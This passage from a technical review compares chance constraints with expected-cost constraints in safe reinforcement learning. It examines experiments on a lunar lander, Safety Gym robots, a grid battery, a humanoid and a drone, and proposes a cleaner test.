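*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) solved three further problems exactly but did not test the union bound. In one, a robot had to stay in a safe area for 15 steps with probability 0.9. The safest policy had a risk of 5.3% and a cost of 11.87, while the optimal policy used the full 10% and cost only 3.63. Performance can therefore depend strongly on the last few percentage points of risk. If failed runs averaged at least 1.9 unsafe steps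 under every policy, no policy could satisfy E[N] ≤ 0.1, because every policy has a risk of at least 5.3%.

The same problem shows how much a coarse grid can distort the results. The optimal policy was safe with probability 90% on the 11 × 11 grid but only 86.35% in 10,000 simulations of the continuous system, so its risk in the continuous system was more than a third above the limit. The grid cells were about as wide as one standard deviation of the noise. In the earlier room example, they were less than half that wide relative to the noise, so the error there may be smaller. The 150 simulations of the room are too few to tell, because their standard error for the failure rate is about 2.4 percentage points.

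Grid errors affect both methods, so they may partly cancel in a comparison of costs, but a safety guarantee has to account for them. Schmid and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the lost safety that is proportional to the cell width. A designer can raise the required safety on the grid by this bound to guarantee the original level on the continuous system. The extra margin makes even the exact method somewhat conservative, and reducing it requires a finer grid.

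## The loss in learning experiments

When a system is too large for a grid, researchers can't compute the performance loss exactly, so they train policies under each constraint and compare how often the policies violate it and how much total reward they earn per run (the return). The measured difference includes training errors as well as the performance loss.

The table covers four studies. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander and two robots in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are the same kind of task with different robots. Shen and colleagues studied a point moving past danger zones, Lu and Yi studied a battery in a power grid, and Mestres and colleagues studied a humanoid robot and a drone.

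| Task | Constraint in training | Limit | Achieved safety | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar lander | None | None | 84.3% | Above 200 |
| Lunar lander | Expected safe fraction | 95% target | 89.0% | Below unconstrained |
| Lunar lander | Chance, whole-run gradient | 95% | 93.3% | Similar to the row above |
| Lunar lander | Chance, step-by-step gradient | 95% | 95.3% | Close to unconstrained |
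| PointGoal1 | None | None | 80.6% ± 14.0 | 14.79 ± 5.15 |
| PointGoal1 | Expected cost | Not given | 89.4% ± 14.4 | 5.63 ± 5.90 |
| PointGoal1 | Chance | Not given | 94.3% ± 5.3 | 6.76 ± 6.08 |
| CarGoal1 | None | None | 79.9% ± 39.9 | 17.65 ± 2.93 |
| CarGoal1 | Expected cost | Not given | 89.4% ± 29.8 | 7.85 ± 7.42 |
| CarGoal1 | Chance | Not given | 99.1% ± 2.0 | 14.62 ± 2.32 |
| Point past danger zones | Chance, one action per state | 83% | 83% | 0.87 |
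| Point past danger zones | Chance, two actions per state | 83% | 83% | 1.83 |
| Battery, known model | Expected cost | Mean cost of 0.045 | At least 85% | 4.455 |
| Battery, known model | Chance | 85% | At least 85% | 4.464 |
| Humanoid, walking | Expected discounted cost | δ = 10% | Curves only | Comparable to unconstrained |
| Drone | Expected discounted cost | δ = 5% | Curves only | Comparable to training with penalties |

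### Navigation around obstacles

Chen and colleagues' most informative experiment is missing from the table because they present it only as a plot. A robot has to reach a goal on a map 10 units wide without touching any of five obstacles. Its policy sets an average velocity for each position and adds random noise. Chen and colleagues trained the policy with fixed penalties instead of limits. In one series they penalized every unsafe step, and in the other they applied a single penalty to any run with a violation. For each penalty they measured the return and the share of safe runs over 500 new runs.

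At the same measured safety, the policies trained with the one-time penalty generally earned more reward. The result held in a second version with one large obstacle, longer runs and a much simpler policy with 16 parameters. Since the training method was the same and the comparison was at equal measured risk, the difference is good evidence that per-step penalties rank policies wrongly. The difference leaves out the loss from an overly tight limit, because the measured risk does not depend on the union bound. The full loss from requiring E[N] ≤ δ would therefore be larger.

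The size of the effect is harder to judge. With 500 runs, a measured safety of 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which matters where the two curves are close. Training also finds only local optima, and may come closer to the true optimum with one kind of charge than with the other.

Unusually, nothing disturbs the robot in this task except the noise in its own policy. That noise moves it by only about 0.035 units per step, and each test run starts at a random safe position, so much of the risk probably depends on where the run starts. A policy that is safe in 95% of runs could be almost perfectly safe from most starting positions and usually fail from a few.

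Chen and colleagues also trained this robot with an automatically adjusted multiplier λ and a safety target of 95%. They compared two estimates of the safety gradient, one that uses only the outcome of the whole run and one that uses an estimated probability of staying safe at each step. Safety approached 95% with both, but the average of λ over training settled at about 20 with the whole-run estimate and about 10 with the per-step estimate. Both methods address the same problem, so λ, the weight on risk, should have been the same for both.

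The difference may arise because λ recovers slowly from an early overshoot. At the step size in these experiments, each failed run raises λ by 0.0019 and each safe run lowers it by 0.0001. If λ overshoots by 10 early in training, bringing it back takes 100,000 of the 250,000 runs, even if every run after the overshoot is safe. Li, Ruan and Geng's quantile method addresses a similar imbalance by taking larger steps when λ falls.

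### Less safety from a stricter constraint

In the lander and Safety Gym experiments, policies trained with an expected-cost constraint were less safe than those trained with the chance constraint. This is puzzling because the expected-cost constraint is stricter. Chen and colleagues explain the Safety Gym results by their theorem that the chance constraint allows a higher return. But the theorem can't explain the lower safety, because every policy that meets the expected-cost constraint also meets the chance constraint.

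The lander's chance constraint requires its speed to stay below 0.9 throughout a run of up to 1,000 steps, with probability 95%. The conversion allows an average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run. The policies trained with the expected-cost constraint broke the speed limit in 11% of landings, so they averaged at least 0.11 unsafe steps per run, more than twice what the conversion allows. Either the policies did not yet satisfy their training constraint, or that constraint was looser than the conversion requires.

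Chen and colleagues give the 95% target for the lander but not the limit they set on the fraction of safe steps. For 1,001 states, the conversion requires 99.995%. A limit of 95% would hardly have mattered, because landings without any constraint would have violated it only if the unsafe ones, about 16% of the total, had been too fast for almost a third of their steps.

With the correct limit, training can be very slow for a purely numerical reason. A policy with a single unsafe step in 11% of its runs misses the chance constraint by 6 percentage points, but it misses the required safe fraction by only 0.006 points, because each unsafe step is one of 1,001. An algorithm that raises λ in proportion to the shortfall will therefore raise it about 1,000 times more slowly. λ must also be 1,001 times as high to produce the same penalty per unsafe step, so with the same step size the effective penalty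 grows about a million times more slowly. A designer can avoid this by limiting E[N] directly instead of the fraction. Chen and colleagues do not report the step sizes for the lander, so it is unclear how much this affected their results.

Training error also occurred without any conversion. With the whole-run gradient, the chance-constrained landers landed safely 93.3% of the time, which was below the target. Changing only the gradient estimate, to the step-by-step gradient, raised this to 95.3%.

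The lander results are still informative about the trade-off. The whole-run gradient gave a similar return to the expected-cost constraint, but with violations in 6.7% of landings instead of 11%. The two methods are more alike than the Safety Gym methods, because both adjust a multiplier and a policy together. If both had finished training, this result would be evidence that the per-step penalty favours worse policies. However, a policy that misses its limit by a factor of two may only need more training.

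### What the Safety Gym averages hide

In Safety Gym, Chen and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and evaluated each policy five times. For the expected-cost constraint, they used DDPG-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the standard deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm. For the chance constraint, they used their own step-by-step gradient. The two methods therefore differ in both learning algorithm and constraint, and they did not test their own method with an expected-cost constraint.

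The results for PointGoal1 are too variable to rank the two constrained methods. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations over ten policies, the difference of 1.13 in return has a standard error of about 2.7. The safety difference of 4.9 percentage points is about the size of its standard error.

In CarGoal1, the expected-cost policies had an average safety of 89.38% with a spread of 29.81. The largest possible standard deviation for values between 0 and 100% with that average is 30.8, so nearly every value must have been close to 0 or 100%. Nine policies at 99.3% and one at zero would give almost exactly the reported figures. Eight at 99.85% and two at zero would match the results for the unconstrained policies.

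If that is what happened, a typical expected-cost policy was as safe as a chance-constrained one, and a single failed training run caused the difference in average safety. The difference in return, about 2.8 standard errors, is harder to dismiss, but either the constraint or the learning algorithm could have caused it.

### Changing the policy instead of the constraint

Shen and colleagues kept the risk limit fixed and changed the kind of policy. In their navigation task, a point has to reach a goal beyond several danger zones, and the reward increases as it gets closer to the goal. With an allowed risk of 17%, the deterministic policy took a detour because the direct route through the middle was too risky. The policy that randomises between two actions sometimes took the direct route and otherwise kept farther from danger. Over 1,000 simulations, its average return was more than twice that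 of the deterministic policy at the same risk.

The advantage disappeared at an allowed risk of about 22%, where the deterministic policy could take the direct route every time. A comparison of constraints can therefore mislead if only one side may randomise. Near 17%, the gain from randomising could easily hide a loss from converting the constraint.

Shen and colleagues also tested the idea on PointGoal2, a harder Safety Gym task. They trained policies with constrained policy optimization and a variant called PCPO at several expected-cost limits, then used a linear program to choose two of these policies and the probability of using each. At some limits, the mixture had a clearly higher return than a single policy with the same expected cost. Where the curve of return against cost was not convex, the mixture did no better, as their theory predicts.

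Their cost limits ranged from about 60 to 180. If each unsafe step costs 1, the union bound gives no information about the risk of a run once the limit reaches 1, and these limits are far higher. The experiment therefore compares policies under ordinary expected-cost limits and does not test a conservative conversion.

The linear program also doesn't match how they mix the two policies. It averages the policies' returns and costs, which is correct if the robot draws one policy at the start of a run and keeps it, but their published algorithm draws again at every step. Switching during a run can produce behaviour unlike that of either policy, as with the robot that passes a pillar on the left or the right, so the return and the risk may differ from the program's prediction.

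Shen and colleagues found that the violation probability over a fixed number of steps rose linearly with the expected cost. The two measures would therefore rank those policies the same way, and a designer could adjust the cost limit until the violation probability reached the desired level. But all these policies were trained with expected-cost limits. A policy trained directly for the chance constraint might not fit this linear relationship, because its violations could be longer but rarer.

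More recent algorithms have not made it easier to isolate the effect of the constraint. Li, Ruan and Geng's quantile method (2025) and Tangri and Calliess's mean-and-variance method (2026) both change the training procedure as well as the constraint, so if one of them outperforms an older algorithm with an expected-cost limit, either change could be responsible. Chen and Paternain argued when they proposed their generalised constraint (2024) that cumulative constraints give less noisy gradients. If so, a short training run will favour a cumulative constraint even when its best policy is worse.

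### A battery in a power grid

Lu and Yi measured separately the loss from an expected-cost limit and the loss from limited data. They simulated a battery in the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 connection points. At each step the battery charges, discharges or does nothing, depending on its charge, the time and the demand for power. The safety cost measures how badly the transmission lines are overloaded. The probability that the total discounted cost exceeds 0.3 must be at most 15%.

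The conversion uses Markov's inequality, so the expected cost must be at most 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. With the true model, the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint earned 4.46376, and the best mixture under the expected-cost limit earned 4.45525. The loss is 0.00851, or about 0.2% of the return.

This percentage makes the loss look smaller than it is, because even a cautious policy earns most of the return. The best deterministic policy under the expected-cost limit earned 4.45213. The chance-constrained optimum earned 0.01163 more, and randomising under the expected-cost limit achieves only about a quarter of that gain. The comparison also allows randomising under the expected-cost limit but not under the chance constraint. If randomising would also help there, the true loss is larger than 0.00851.

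Lu and Yi then hid the transition probabilities and estimated them from samples. For both constraints, they used the same sets of plausible models and allowed only policies that passed a worst-case test. Under the chance constraint, they found the optimal deterministic policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples for each state and action. Under the expected-cost limit, they found no acceptable policy in any trial with 10,000 samples or fewer.

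With 20,000 samples, the average return under the expected-cost limit was 0.01105 below the chance-constrained optimum. About three quarters of this gap came from the conversion, and the rest from caution about the unknown model. With a million samples, the part due to caution fell from 0.00254 to 0.00036, while the loss from the conversion stayed the same.

The chance constraint needed less data, even though designers usually choose expectations because they are easier. One likely reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, while a discounted cost can be much larger. The same uncertainty about the transitions can therefore cause a larger error in the expected cost, and the limit of 0.045 allows little error. The result may not carry over to neural networks, because here the planner could search a small finite problem and didn't have to estimate a gradient from rare failures.

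### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their theory covers the chance constraint directly, but in practice that constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because violations give such a sparse signal. They therefore used the discounted expected cost described earlier, smoothed so that the cost rises slightly as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set.

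Early training may explain the stalling. An untrained humanoid violates the constraint in nearly every run, so nearly every run has the same outcome under the chance constraint. These outcomes don't show which actions made a violation less likely. Counting unsafe steps still distinguishes a run with 10 from a run with 100, so the policy can improve before it completes a safe run.

The algorithm starts from the update that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning method, would make. If that update is acceptable for safety, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise it looks for the nearest update direction ξ that satisfies

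a·v + g·ξ + (b/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

where v is the estimated expected cost minus its limit, g is the gradient of that cost, and a and b are positive constants. When v is negative, the policy has some room to become riskier. When v is positive, the update must reduce the estimated cost.

The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, it had to stay balanced and keep its body high enough and nearly upright. It had to keep its body at least 0.4 m high while squatting, and its body and head no higher than 0.2 m while crawling. The drone flew to changing targets while staying at least 0.1 m from the edge of its arena and from obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

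Mestres and colleagues trained each method five times and measured the share of simulated runs with at least one violation. Their walking policies had far fewer violations than ordinary PPO and eventually earned comparable rewards. In the drone task, PPO included penalties for unsafe behaviour, but it still achieved a higher return by allowing more violations. Raising the penalties made its training unstable.

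On the squatting task, they also compared several methods that limit or penalise an expected cost. Their algorithm was safer and had a higher return than constrained policy optimization. It was also safer than PPO with a multiplier, at nearly the same return. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as their algorithm, but only with a suitable penalty, which varied from task to task. The cost limits differed in some details, but the result still shows that the choice of optimiser can change both safety and return. A comparison like the one in CarGoal1 therefore doesn't show that the constraint caused such differences.

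The trained policies also worked on the real humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues do not report the number of hardware trials or their violation rate. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% for the drone and 10% for the humanoid, they would need 59 drone flights and 29 humanoid runs of each task, all without a violation.

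The paper acknowledges gaps between its theory and these experiments. The guarantees require more simulated runs per update and smaller steps than the experiments used. The paper can't tightly bound the errors from learned cost estimates and from reusing data. The crawling task falls partly outside the theory because its height limit was tightened during training.

The published settings show a wide gap between the theory and the experiments. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters. Even if the allowed gradient error is as large as the largest possible component of a single sample, the theory requires over 5 million simulated runs per update, but training used 4,096 short segments. The theory also guarantees that an initial violation shrinks by a factor of 1 − ah per update, where h is the step size. For squatting, a was 0.00002 and h was 0.5, so the guaranteed reduction over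 roughly 6,000 updates is only about 6%. The theory therefore does not explain the low violation rates observed in simulation.

### A clean test

A clean test would change only the constraint and keep the optimiser, the network, the amount of tuning and everything else the same. The violation flag makes this easy, because the same algorithm for constrained MDPs can count every unsafe step under the conversion and only the first under the chance constraint, with no discounting in either case. Both policies should receive the flag as an input, so that the chance-constrained policy doesn't gain an advantage from extra information about whether it has already failed. Both should also have the same freedom to randomise.

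The researcher first trains one policy under each cost, with a limit of δ in both cases. If both policies reach the best performance their constraints allow, the difference in return is the full performance loss. The researcher then raises the limit on E[N] until both policies fail in the same measured share of runs. Any difference in return that remains comes from wrong ranking, and the rest of the original difference came from the overly tight limit.

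Each result should include E[N] as well as the share of failed runs. Reporting E[N] would have settled the question about the lander, because readers could have checked whether the policies met the converted limit. The two figures together also give the mean violation length.

Such a test needs about 1,900 runs of a policy to measure a risk of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point. Variation between training runs is often the larger problem. With spreads like those in PointGoal1, a researcher would have to train more than 200 policies per method for a difference of 1.13 in return to reach two standard errors.

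The stalling on the humanoid suggests that one cost function may be easier to learn from than the other, even with the same optimiser. Plotting return and risk throughout training would show whether one method is still improving. Starting both methods from the same partly trained policy, which already completes some runs safely, would reduce the chance constraint's early disadvantage.

None of these learning experiments trains a neural network on both costs and reports the return at equal measured risk with each converted limit met. Chen and colleagues come closest with their navigation curves, since they use the same penalty method and compare policies at equal measured risk. However, the curves measure only the loss from wrong ranking, and the policies lack the flag. Lu and Yi's battery test has an exact reference and treats model uncertainty the same way for both constraints, but it allows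 mixtures for only one of them.

The room and fishery problems, which Schmid and colleagues solved with dynamic programming, would be a useful starting point. A learning algorithm that can't reproduce the losses they found on those small problems is unlikely to measure the loss reliably on a humanoid.
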